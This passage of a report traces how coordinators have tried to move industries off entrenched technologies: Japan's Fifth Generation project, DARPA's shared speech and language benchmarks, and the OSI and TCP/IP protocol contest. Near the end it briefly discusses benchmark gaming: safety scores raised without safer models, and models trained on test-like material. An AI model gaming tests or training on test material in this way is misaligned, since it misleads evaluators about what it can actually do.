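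A coordinator would have to overcome the commercial advantage that made current methods spread. "There's no law that says you have to use RLHF", Gleave said, but a developer without it would be at a disadvantage. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) makes a model follow instructions and stops it from insulting customers, so companies would pay for it even if they had no concern about catastrophic risks. Gleave hopes that researchers can develop other safety methods that are just as attractive, which would make a coordinator unnecessary.

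Some of the approaches that differ more from the shared one are unlikely to pass this test. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai think it avoids most of the weaknesses in the table, but they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. A company that adopted it alone would lose customers, and if companies agreed to adopt it together, any of them could gain customers by breaking the agreement. A temporary subsidy would not solve this cooperation problem. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to develop such systems because they don't face the same pressure to keep up with competitors.

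## Japan's Fifth Generation project: a ministry chooses an architecture

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year attempt to move computing to a different kind of machine. Conventional computers carried out one instruction after another. MITI wanted computers in which many processors would work on a problem at once and draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and it chose one style of programming, logic programming, as the basis for the hardware and the software. The project was called "Fifth Generation" because engineers at the time counted four generations of computer, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips.

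MITI had already helped Japan to dominate the market for memory chips by funding and coordinating a joint project on chip technology, according to *A Historical Perspective on Developing Foundations iInfo Information Systems* (2009) by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming. But critics abroad said that Japan only copied American inventions. MITI hoped to answer them and to overtake the US industry with a new kind of computer.

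### Why logic programming looked like a good bet

In most programming languages, the programmer writes a list of steps. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. This is a two-line program in Prolog, the logic language with which the project started:

```
parent(aiko, ken).  parent(ken, yumi).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

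The first line gives two facts, that Aiko is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yumi. The second line gives a rule, that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Aiko's grandchildren, the computer looks for a child of Aiko, finds Ken, then looks for a child of Ken and finds Yumi. If Aiko also had a childless daughter and the computer tried her first, it would reach a dead end, go back and try Ken. Programmers call this backtracking. Each step of reasoning is a logical inference, and the project measured its machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

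The order in which the computer tries Aiko's children doesn't affect the answer, so separate processors could try them at the same time. Logic programming therefore seemed well suited to parallel hardware, which is hard to use with a program written as a fixed sequence. It also suited expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, which companies were starting to try. And since American AI researchers mostly used a different language, Lisp, Japan would not start behind.

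MITI did not choose the architecture hastily, but it had little evidence for its choice. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. A committee began work in 1979, held well over a hundred meetings and settled the target technologies by the end of 1981. Yet Furukawa says that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project began. The committee also discussed high-performance workstations and distributed computing, which turned out to be much closer to where the industry was going.

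### The institute and its money

To do the research, MITI and private companies jointly founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982. Its members, Japan's computer manufacturers and other electronics firms, competed with each other but lent researchers to ICOT. These researchers worked together for a few years and then returned to their employers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts around 100 young engineers.

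The plan was to finish with a prototype of about 1,000 processors that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. MITI divided the work into three stages and later added a year to the last one.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | About 8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | About 22 billion |
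| Final | 1989–1992 | Complete prototype, then a year of evaluation and improvement | About 21 billion, plus 3.6 billion for the added year |

Total spending was about 54 billion yen, which Ishikawa converts to $417 million. MITI covered the research budget, so companies could join cheaply, and their membership was weak evidence that they intended to sell the new machines. Annual spending stayed below 1 per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development, and the companies went on developing conventional computers.

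MITI funded the invention of a new technology, but it did not pay anyone to use it or require companies to sell it. The US Navy, by contrast, had given light-water reactors their head start by ordering them for its submarines.

### What ICOT built and what the companies adopted

ICOT first built a workstation called the PSI, with an operating system written entirely in an extended version of Prolog. It then moved to parallel machines, but Prolog had no built-in way to describe several processes running at once. Backtracking made this harder to add, because a processor that reverses a choice may have to undo results that other processors have already used. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the designers left backtracking out to keep the system manageable.

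In KL1, the replacement language, a program commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. In the family example, a program that committed to Aiko's childless daughter would never get to Ken unless the programmer had written the search explicitly. Furukawa regarded the new design as the project's most important achievement, because one team could now build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it. But KL1 gave up automatic search, which had been part of logic programming's appeal.

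The hardware met the project's own speed target. In an evaluation, the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and a colleague reported a speed of 150 million LIPS, which was within the planned range but only 15 per cent of the upper figure. They also described KL1 as an excellent system for parallel logic programming. ICOT wrote programs for legal reasoning, theorem proving, circuit design and genetic data analysis, but these remained demonstrations that no customer used in practice.

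The machines did badly against ordinary computers. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) says that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware to be the project's main failure. Tick is a sympathetic source who had worked at ICOT and admired it. LIPS figures are also of little use to customers, because someone who wants to run a payroll or draw a circuit doesn't need logical inferences as such.

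The companies adopted almost none of it. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported at the end of the project that most participants had built only one-off prototypes and had not put them into production. Hewitt writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that Japanese companies "refused to productize ICOT hardware". In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

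Even a free copy was hard to use, because the larger KL1 programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI then funded a two-year follow-on project, and one of its main tasks was to move KL1 to Unix, an operating system common on workstations. This would have let outsiders try the technology cheaply, but it came after the main project had ended.

### Why the companies did not switch

With hindsight, MITI chose a poor route to machine intelligence in logic programming, but that can't be why the companies turned it down in 1992. Neural networks were not yet a strong alternative, and the companies were comparing ICOT's machines with ordinary computers. Logic programming looks like a poor choice now because today's AI models learn from data instead of rules that people write down. MITI was right about parallel hardware, as Hewitt also acknowledges, and today's models run on chips that perform thousands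 of calculations at once.

Ordinary computers were improving very quickly. The speed of a single ICOT processor roughly quadrupled every three years. If general-purpose chips improved at the same rate, a special-purpose machine that started ten times faster would lose its lead in five years unless its maker kept redesigning it. Makers of general-purpose chips could pay for new designs from sales to a huge number of customers, while ICOT's machines had hardly any. This explains well why the hardware failed, but not why the language did. Prolog also ran on ordinary computers, so faster chips should have helped it spread.

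Feigenbaum's evaluation suggests a third reason: companies had little to gain by switching. It attributes the manufacturers' disenchantment to the lack of applications that customers found effective and to the use of a language outside the mainstream. To adopt ICOT's approach, a customer would have had to buy a new machine, retrain its programmers and rewrite its software all at once, for programs that had only been demonstrated. By contrast, the hybrid AI models described earlier spread easily because a developer could change some layers of a network and keep nearly everything else.

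Japan's main computer manufacturers lacked evidence that the new machines would be better for their customers once everyone had switched. Lock-in, with each company waiting for the others to move, does not explain their reluctance well, because ICOT brought them together for more than ten years, so they could learn each other's intentions. Even if they had all switched, Japan would have had computers that could not run most of the world's software, and a national ministry could not bring over enough of the world's users to change that.

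Chip progress and the lack of useful applications explain most of what happened. The lack of applications probably mattered more, because a program that customers badly wanted could have justified slow or expensive hardware, at least for a few years.

### Was it meant to produce commercial computers?

Some historians think this is the wrong way to judge the project. Garvey's *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019) describes the project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. It was open to foreigners, and MITI planned no commercial products. In Garvey's account, American computer experts portrayed it as an economic threat, and people later remembered it as a failure.

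Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project as ICOT's research director, told Creative Computing in 1984 that its purpose was to develop basic technology, and that companies could look after short-term benefits by themselves. This supports the claim that MITI never planned to sell anything. But in the same interview Fuchi said he expected the real impact to be on personal computers. He therefore thought the technology would reach ordinary users, and it didn't.

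The project has a stronger claim to success as research and training. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya, 1997) examined whether the usual reasons for companies to do research together applied to ICOT. Combining different companies' expertise may have mattered less than in MITI's earlier chip project, but lending researchers to a temporary institute was an effective way around a Japanese labour market in which they seldom changed employer. Odagiri and colleagues considered the spread of the resulting knowledge the most important benefit, but doubted that the project could be a model for others.

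Evaluators at the time also praised the training. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thought that the researchers lent by their employers had learned more than any course could have taught them and had made lasting contacts abroad. The New York Times estimated that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. If it trained 1,000, it cost about $400,000 per engineer, which is a lot to pay for training alone. Nobody knows what they would have learned by staying with their employers.

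Abroad, the project changed how governments organised research much more than it changed computers. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* says that a conference Japan held on the project in October 1981 convinced European delegations that the Japanese government had a better way of organising industrial research. The European Commission responded with a programme called ESPRIT, and Britain with one called Alvey, in which companies and universities collaborated on early-stage research. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. These governments and companies all copied MITI's method years before anyone could tell whether it worked.

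### Strategic Computing spread its bets

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also responded, starting the Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* presents it as the American counterpart to the Fifth Generation. Its goals for machine intelligence were just as ambitious, and the New York Times mentions tanks that could navigate on their own. But DARPA set military tasks and paid universities and companies to try several designs of parallel computer, rather than tying the programme to one programming language or machine. It also funded work on vision and on speech and language, where its shared tests would have a lasting effect.

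Strategic Computing did not produce the machine intelligence it was meant to either. Thinking Machines, a Massachusetts company whose parallel computers DARPA had supported, went bankrupt in 1994, and American makers of specialised Lisp machines had already lost much of their market to ordinary workstations. These companies used different designs and languages from ICOT's, and they had paying customers. Their failures are good evidence that general-purpose chips would have beaten ICOT's hardware whatever language MITI had chosen.

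Spreading its money across several designs did not protect DARPA from ordinary chips, since all its parallel computers had to compete with them. But it let DARPA drop one design and continue with the rest of the programme. At ICOT, the hardware, operating system and applications all depended on logic programming, so MITI could not drop it without starting again.

### Does central coordination work only for catching up?

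The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey would probably not be surprised that MITI failed. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that central coordination works when a country is catching up, because planners can see what the leaders have done. At the frontier, nobody knows which direction is right, and progress depends on many independent attempts. Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Frey thinks Japan's coordinated economy was good at this kind of improvement but stalled when innovation moved to software.

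MITI used a similar method in its memory-chip project and in the Fifth Generation, but it worked only in the memory-chip project, where the goal was clear. Companies already made memory chips and knew that customers wanted more memory on each one. In the Fifth Generation, MITI had to guess what kind of computer people would want ten years later.

Two projects are a small sample, however, and most attempts at the frontier fail whoever pays for them. Thinking Machines, a private company, also failed. Worldwide, MITI was also adding to the variety that Frey values, because almost nobody else was spending this much on computers for logic programming. A funder that backs an unfashionable approach may be centralising research in its own country while making it more diverse worldwide.

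Frey's evidence from AI is also weaker now. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years but still scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, while leaner methods had passed 20 per cent. Later language models scored far above 5 per cent on the original version of the test. This does not prove that scale was enough, because developers had also changed their training methods, but they made those changes within the approach that Frey expected to fall behind.

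His argument is more convincing about how long a coordinator will stay with a mistake. MITI negotiated the budget with the finance ministry every year, so it had a regular chance to stop or change direction. The project replaced Prolog with KL1 but kept logic programming and the special hardware until the end, even as ordinary workstations improved. A company selling such machines would have run out of money sooner. ICOT had no sales to lose, and the project had no rival design whose results MITI could compare with ICOT's.

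## DARPA's shared tests: a funder moves language research to statistical methods

In the 1980s, while MITI was backing a single design, DARPA started paying for comparisons between rival methods of recognising speech. DARPA, the US military research agency that ran Strategic Computing, gave competing groups the same task and scored their systems on recordings that were new to the systems. By the early 2000s, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on speech and language, although DARPA never told anyone which method to use.

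### Funding on trust

Early language programs relied on hand-written rules about, for example, grammar or which sounds can follow each other. In the 1950s many researchers expected new linguistic theories to make such rules good enough for translation and speech recognition. Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, date the boom in machine translation from 1954, when it was first demonstrated publicly, to 1966, when a US committee called ALPAC published a sobering report on the field.

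The report's author was John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he attacked speech recognition much more harshly, comparing its appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline" or extracting gold from the sea. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) say that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more rule-based speech programme between 1972 and 1975.

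Elsewhere in AI, DARPA was generous and asked for little in return. Its first head of computing research believed in funding people rather than projects, and in 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million, worth over $20 million in 2023. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 26 language researchers, quotes a senior researcher who called this "patient money". This way of funding also left DARPA with no good way to tell whether a project was working. According to a history of Strategic Computing cited by Koch and Peterson, the agency's managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, and one way to assess a project was to watch how nervous the speaker looked. Researchers also avoided embarrassing each other in front of the managers.

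*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how this led researchers to declare a grant's problems solved when it ended and propose something more ambitious. In 1988 Kenneth Church presented a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, although colleagues had told him the problem was already solved. He was frightened to present such a modest topic, but the audience was pleased to see something that worked. By his account, everyone knew that the earlier claims were false and nobody was saying so. Like the ten developers who are all willing to move, the researchers needed to learn that others agreed with them.

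### How the shared test worked

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition to measure what the agency was getting for its money. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. DARPA chose a task and gave every group the same training data, which for speech meant recordings with correct transcripts. Another set of recordings stayed hidden until the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, scored all the systems the same way as a neutral referee. According to Koch and Peterson, the winner would get the grant, but every group had to share its methods. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework, or benchmarking.

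The usual score for speech is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the speaker actually said. If someone says "show me flights to Boston" and the system writes "show flights to Austin", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. The formula counts the missing "me" as heavily as the wrong city. Researchers knew that it was crude, but it gave the same answer whoever calculated it.

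Shared tests existed before DARPA adopted them. The engineer Bill Highleyman set out many of the method's principles in 1959 and mailed his data to other researchers, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Researchers in document search had used shared tests since the 1960s. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's view, DARPA added the authority and money to make the method a norm.

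The test also weakened one reason researchers had for keeping their existing methods. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers for the main computational linguistics conference used to favour papers from their own school of thought. A method was therefore worth more to a researcher the more others used it, which is an increasing return to adoption. Once reviewers began to judge papers by their scores, a good result counted whichever school it came from.

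In the ten-developer example, each developer gained 0.5 from every fellow user, so one that moved alone from the old technology to the better one fell from 7.5 to 5. If a coordinator reduced that benefit to 0.2, staying would be worth 3 + (9 × 0.2) = 4.8 and moving alone would still be worth 5. Each developer would then move without waiting for the others, and the coordinator would not need to know in advance which technology was better.

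### Statistical methods win the tests

Only two systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered one built on rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered one built on a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. Researchers estimate the probabilities from recordings. Given a new recording A, the system looks for the words W with the highest value of

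P(A | W) × P(W),

where P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce that recording, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say W at all. Suppose a recording fits "an ice man" with a probability of 0.03 and "a nice man" with a probability of 0.02. If people say the second phrase ten times as often, its product is almost seven times as large, so the system chooses it. Nobody has to write a rule for this. More recordings and more text improve the estimates, while a rule-based system gets better only when somebody writes better rules.

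BBN's system won by a small margin. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson's sources for this period include John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries, so this is partly the winners' account. Makhoul recalled that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". A score that both sides had accepted beforehand settled the dispute within two years, after arguments about theory had failed to do so.

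The speech tests then became harder. A NIST chart reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* starts in 1988 with people reading sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, then moves to newspaper text with up to 20,000, and later to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Progress on the easier tests did not fully carry over to the harder ones. *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, in Speech Technology Magazine, reports that the error rate in NIST's tests on telephone conversations was still 25 to 30 per cent, about ten times the rate for simpler problems. By 2019, according to Church and Hestness, several companies had reported error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, that were within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. They do not conclude that machines had become as good as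 people, and they mention a persistent gap between results on academic tests and on the tasks that sponsors care about.

Researchers working on written language took longer to adopt shared tests. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), the report of a December 1988 meeting, reports little agreement on training or test sets. Even groups that measured their own performance often compared it only with their earlier results. By 1991 DARPA was running programmes in both speech and written language, and Wayne, in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, wrote that they "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

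In the early 1990s few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section, but a decade later almost all of them did. In 1993 Church and others started a small workshop for research based on large collections of text, because the main conference had little room for it. The workshop grew into a major conference, and the differences between the two conferences largely disappeared. Church later thought that his side had been too successful, since "now there is no longer much room for anything else". The researchers who spoke to Gururaja and colleagues also remembered statistical models displacing rules, and dated the rise of shared tests to the late 1990s and early 2000s.

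Most of this evidence comes from people's memories, and an evaluation section doesn't necessarily mean that a paper used statistical methods, because researchers can score a rule-based system too. But the people who recall the change agree on its direction, including those who regret it.

### Did the tests cause the change?

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends: A tribute to Charles Wayne*, credits Wayne with restarting the funding of speech and language research, and says no other kind of programme could have been funded in the United States at the time. Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, gives much the same history. Both men took part in the change and approve of it, so they may overstate the importance of one manager's decision.

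Companies had already developed the winning method. Church and Hestness associate the return of statistical methods in the 1990s with IBM's speech group and AT&T's Bell Labs, corporate laboratories that could pay for their own research. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s. According to Makhoul, they had previously done badly mainly because computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to estimate the many probabilities they required. A shared test in 1970 might therefore have favoured rule-based methods.

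Church has also suggested that each generation of researchers rebels against the one before, so the field swings between data and theory about every 20 years. This fits the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s reasonably well. By that pattern, the field should have returned to theory in the 2010s, but it adopted neural networks and became even more dependent on data.

Faster computers and larger datasets were probably the main cause of the shift, because statistical systems would not have won without them. They would also have made those systems attractive to companies even without DARPA's competitions. But the timing suggests that the tests mattered too. DARPA's competitions began in speech, where statistical methods first won, and researchers on written language adopted those methods after they had tests of their own. DARPA most likely brought the change forward by some years, particularly in universities,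 where a researcher could otherwise have defended a favourite theory for a whole career.

DARPA had unusual power over these researchers because they had so little other funding. One of Liberman's colleagues complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again", but people took part anyway. A government would have much less leverage over AI developers today. Church told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters", and they report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

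### From several methods to one

Koch and Peterson argue that DARPA's shared tests later helped to draw AI research into a single approach. For about 25 years before that, the tests supported a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of popularity. Because datasets were small and computers were slow, these methods had fairly close scores, so researchers could choose among them on other grounds, such as how easy a model was to explain.

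Journals also asked for more than a final score. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 90 per cent accuracy with 1,000 examples and 92 per cent with a million, while another goes from 70 to 95 per cent. A learning curve shows that the first is much better when data are scarce. Tables of best scores, which have largely replaced learning curves, show only that the second reaches higher accuracy.

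The balance changed in 2012 with ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. Its organisers had collected 1.3 million labelled images, far more than academic researchers had ever had. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000, and its inventors trained it on graphics processors. The other families of methods could not benefit nearly as much from the extra data and computation.

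After that, researchers could reliably improve their scores by training larger networks on more data. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that the gains might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Suppose each research group can either gain one point for certain or take a 5 per cent chance of finding a new method worth ten points. The safe choice is better for each group, because the gamble is worth half a point on average. But if 20 groups gambled, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would find a new method, which everyone could then use. Exploration is therefore partly a cooperation problem, and someone has to keep funding it.

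To test the claim, Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for five families of methods from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. The other methods' share of the growing field fell, but the amount of work on them did not, although Koch and Peterson describe them as fading away. As with the other measures of narrowing, the figures would look the same if deep learning were simply better.

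The tests also cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers judged by a single score had kept using several methods until one of them began to improve predictably with scale, and companies would have wanted accurate systems even without competitions. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues more carefully that the tests and large networks reinforced each other. Tests rewarded accuracy, which large networks were good at, and because nobody could easily explain how the networks worked, researchers had little except test scores to judge them by.

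### The case for a single score

Defenders of shared tests can use the same history to argue the opposite. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s because they were difficult to train, and most of the field preferred support vector machines and Bayesian models. AlexNet's inventors entered a competition and won by a margin too large to dismiss, so they did not have to persuade anyone that this judgement was mistaken. Hidden Markov models had won in much the same way in 1987 and 1988. In both cases the tests helped researchers to abandon a dominant approach, which is what a coordinator facing lock-in would want.

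The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution and gives evidence that the competition rewarded more than adaptation to one set of photographs. Researchers retrained the main networks of the period on a deliberately different set of images, which was the same size but full of errors. The accuracy figures changed, but the ranking of the networks did not. The essay warns that rankings of language models are less stable, partly because some models have trained on material that resembles the test.

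Critics reply that tests had earlier helped to push neural networks aside. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed their neglect until 2011 on a lack of funding for ideas that did not score well immediately. Others strongly disagreed and thought that comparing results had moved the field forward. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of machine translation, where researchers had tried neural networks by 1997 but statistical systems stayed ahead until the mid-2010s. The statistical systems had benefited from years of adjustment, and a new system had to match all of that before its scores looked respectable. Lotfi and colleagues accept that the tests eventually confirmed that the neural systems were better.

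Both sides are right about different stages of a technology's development. A shared test is very good at moving people to a method that already works better, even an unpopular one, but it doesn't help a method that would be better after ten more years of work. Neural networks survived until 2012 because a few researchers kept working on them despite poor scores.

### Proposals for several kinds of test

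Lotfi and colleagues think a single score is particularly risky for safety research. A transcript is right or wrong whoever checks it, but people disagree about what it means for a model to be safe or aligned with human values. If the field settles on a convenient measure too early, researchers may raise their scores without making models safer. This is less of a problem for some narrow questions, such as whether a model will reveal someone's password to a stranger. Lotfi and colleagues also warn that governments are starting to write tests into regulation, where mistakes are much harder to correct.

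They would keep shared tests. They propose that conferences run several rankings at once, for example one for test performance and another for novelty, and accept the best papers from each, so that a paper with a new approach and mediocre scores could get in. They also suggest choosing at random between papers of nearly equal quality, because hurried reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Finally, they want long-term funding and separate venues for research that cannot be judged with existing tests.

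*Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes PeerBench, a supervised test that researchers would run as a community alongside open tests, with hidden questions that they replace regularly. The proposal addresses cheating more than narrowness. It could make scores more trustworthy, but the test could still reward only one kind of progress.

Several parts of Lotfi and colleagues' plan already exist. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judges papers on significance and correctness and does not require novelty or a better test score. The International Conference on Machine Learning has a separate track for position papers, where their own paper appeared, and in 2026 it began giving awards for careful reviewing. Some research funders use lotteries to choose between good applications. It is unclear whether any of this has made AI research more varied. A journal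 can publish an unusual method once somebody has developed it, but a researcher who needs ten years and a lot of computation to make one competitive still has to find a funder who will accept poor scores in the meantime.

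## Internet protocols: government mandates for OSI against the spread of TCP/IP

A research group could adopt a statistical method on its own and still score well on DARPA's tests, but a network protocol is useful only if others adopt it too. A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data, such as how to address a message and what to do if part of it gets lost. A computer that follows different rules from the others can't reach them, however good its own rules are. If 200 computers are split evenly between two incompatible protocols, 10,000 (100 × 100) of the 19,900 possible pairs can't communicate.

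Coordinators have tried to change the protocols of large networks several times, with very different results. In 1983 DARPA moved its own network to the TCP/IP protocols by cutting off computers that had not switched. A few years later, governments in several countries told their agencies to buy a rival set of protocols, OSI, but TCP/IP kept spreading. Internet engineers then designed IPv6 to replace part of TCP/IP, but almost three decades later the Internet still uses both the old version and the new one.

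### The ARPANET cutover of 1983

DARPA, then known as ARPA, opened the ARPANET in 1969. It was the first packet-switched network, which divided messages into small blocks, called packets, and sent each one separately. Its computers communicated through a protocol called NCP, which could not support the radio and satellite networks that DARPA later began to build. In 1973 researchers began developing a replacement that would connect computers on different kinds of network. This became the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol, or TCP/IP.

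*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) required every organisation on the ARPANET to start converting its computers from NCP to TCP/IP by 1 January 1982 and finish before 1 January 1983, when NCP would go out of service. New computers were to use TCP/IP only. During that year, DARPA provided relay computers that ran both protocols. To copy a file from an NCP computer to a TCP/IP computer, a user copied it to a relay first, then from the relay to its destination.

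Postel also estimated how the year would go. The last column below shows how many pairs would need a relay, which is the number of NCP-only computers times the number of TCP-only ones.

| Date | All computers | Both protocols | NCP only | TCP/IP only | Pairs needing a relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 200 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| July 1982 | 225 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| September 1982 | 230 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
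| December 1982 | 245 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 1 January 1983 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

These figures are forecasts that Postel called "rather speculative", but they show how running both protocols made it safe to move early. In January 1982, a computer that dropped NCP for TCP/IP could have reached only 22 of the other 199 directly, while one that added TCP/IP and kept NCP could have reached all of them.

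Adding a protocol still took work, and an organisation would have lost little by putting it off while most others still used NCP. DARPA's deadline gave it a reason to start. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), the agency stopped supporting NCP on 1 January 1983, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. DARPA had also paid researchers to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix, which saved many organisations from writing their own.

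DARPA did not have to keep up the pressure, because a computer that went back to NCP would have had nobody to communicate with. The group was also unusually easy to coordinate, because there were only a few hundred computers and many of their owners depended on DARPA for their connection and their research money.

### How a committee designed OSI

OSI stands for Open Systems Interconnection. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to create standards that would let computers from different makers work together. They also wanted to make it easier to compete with IBM and the national telephone monopolies, which preferred network designs that protected their existing businesses. The idea also appealed to large customers such as General Motors, which had dozens of factories and hundreds of suppliers, much of whose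 equipment was incompatible.

The committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided communication into seven layers. The lowest dealt with cables and the highest with applications such as email. Different groups could then write standards for different layers at the same time.

Russell blames OSI's failure mainly on its openness. Any interested party could join the design process, and each standard had to go through three drafts before it was final. Delegates argued over whether a standard should say "you will comply" or "you should comply". Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a connection before sending any data, as with a phone call. Most of the computer researchers wanted each packet to travel independently. The committee could not choose, so it included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. IBM's representatives took advantage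 of such disputes, and one American delegate recalled that they skilfully manipulated the others.

By the mid-1980s, OSI looked certain to win. Computer companies, the European Economic Community and national governments on three continents supported it. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* quotes a July 1987 memo in which the department planned to make OSI the only mandatory set of protocols two years after the government formally approved it. The department, which included DARPA, had forced its contractors onto TCP/IP less than five years earlier.

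### What the US mandate required

In August 1988 the US government published the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP, a subset of OSI's many options chosen so that products from different companies would be compatible. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for GOSIP when they bought network products. Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany published their own versions.

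*GOSIP Overview*, a guide from the period, calls the standard "compulsory and binding" for new purchases and major upgrades. But in practice agencies had many ways to avoid OSI, as *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) made clear in the month the rule took effect. Vint Cerf was one of the two main designers of TCP/IP, but he was writing for the Internet's governing board, which officially supported adding OSI to the Internet.

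The rule covered what agencies bought, not what they used. An agency did not have to replace existing equipment, and could add compatible devices to an old network without converting it. It could also buy TCP/IP products to run alongside OSI. The head of an agency could waive the rule if OSI would interfere with the agency's mission or cost too much. NIST, which issued the standard, was not responsible for enforcing it. The second version of the standard, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), still let agencies buy other protocols "for the indefinite future".

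These exceptions were hard to avoid because OSI was unfinished. In 1990 few commercial OSI products were in use, and ISO was still working on standards for routing, network management and directories of users. Nearly two years after the mandate began, NIST still told agencies in *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) that complete open solutions were not yet available.

The Corporation for Open Systems, which companies had formed to promote and test OSI, had the same difficulty. In 1987 it chose TCP/IP for its internal network because its supplier, Sun Microsystems, did not yet support OSI. Michael Grant, who helped run that network, recalled in an email discussion among Internet veterans that the corporation's members asked the staff to use OSI for their own work. "We basically ignored them", he wrote (Grant 2022, *GOSIP & compliance*). Some of the corporation's computers used one OSI transport protocol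 and some used another, and he says there was no way to connect them.

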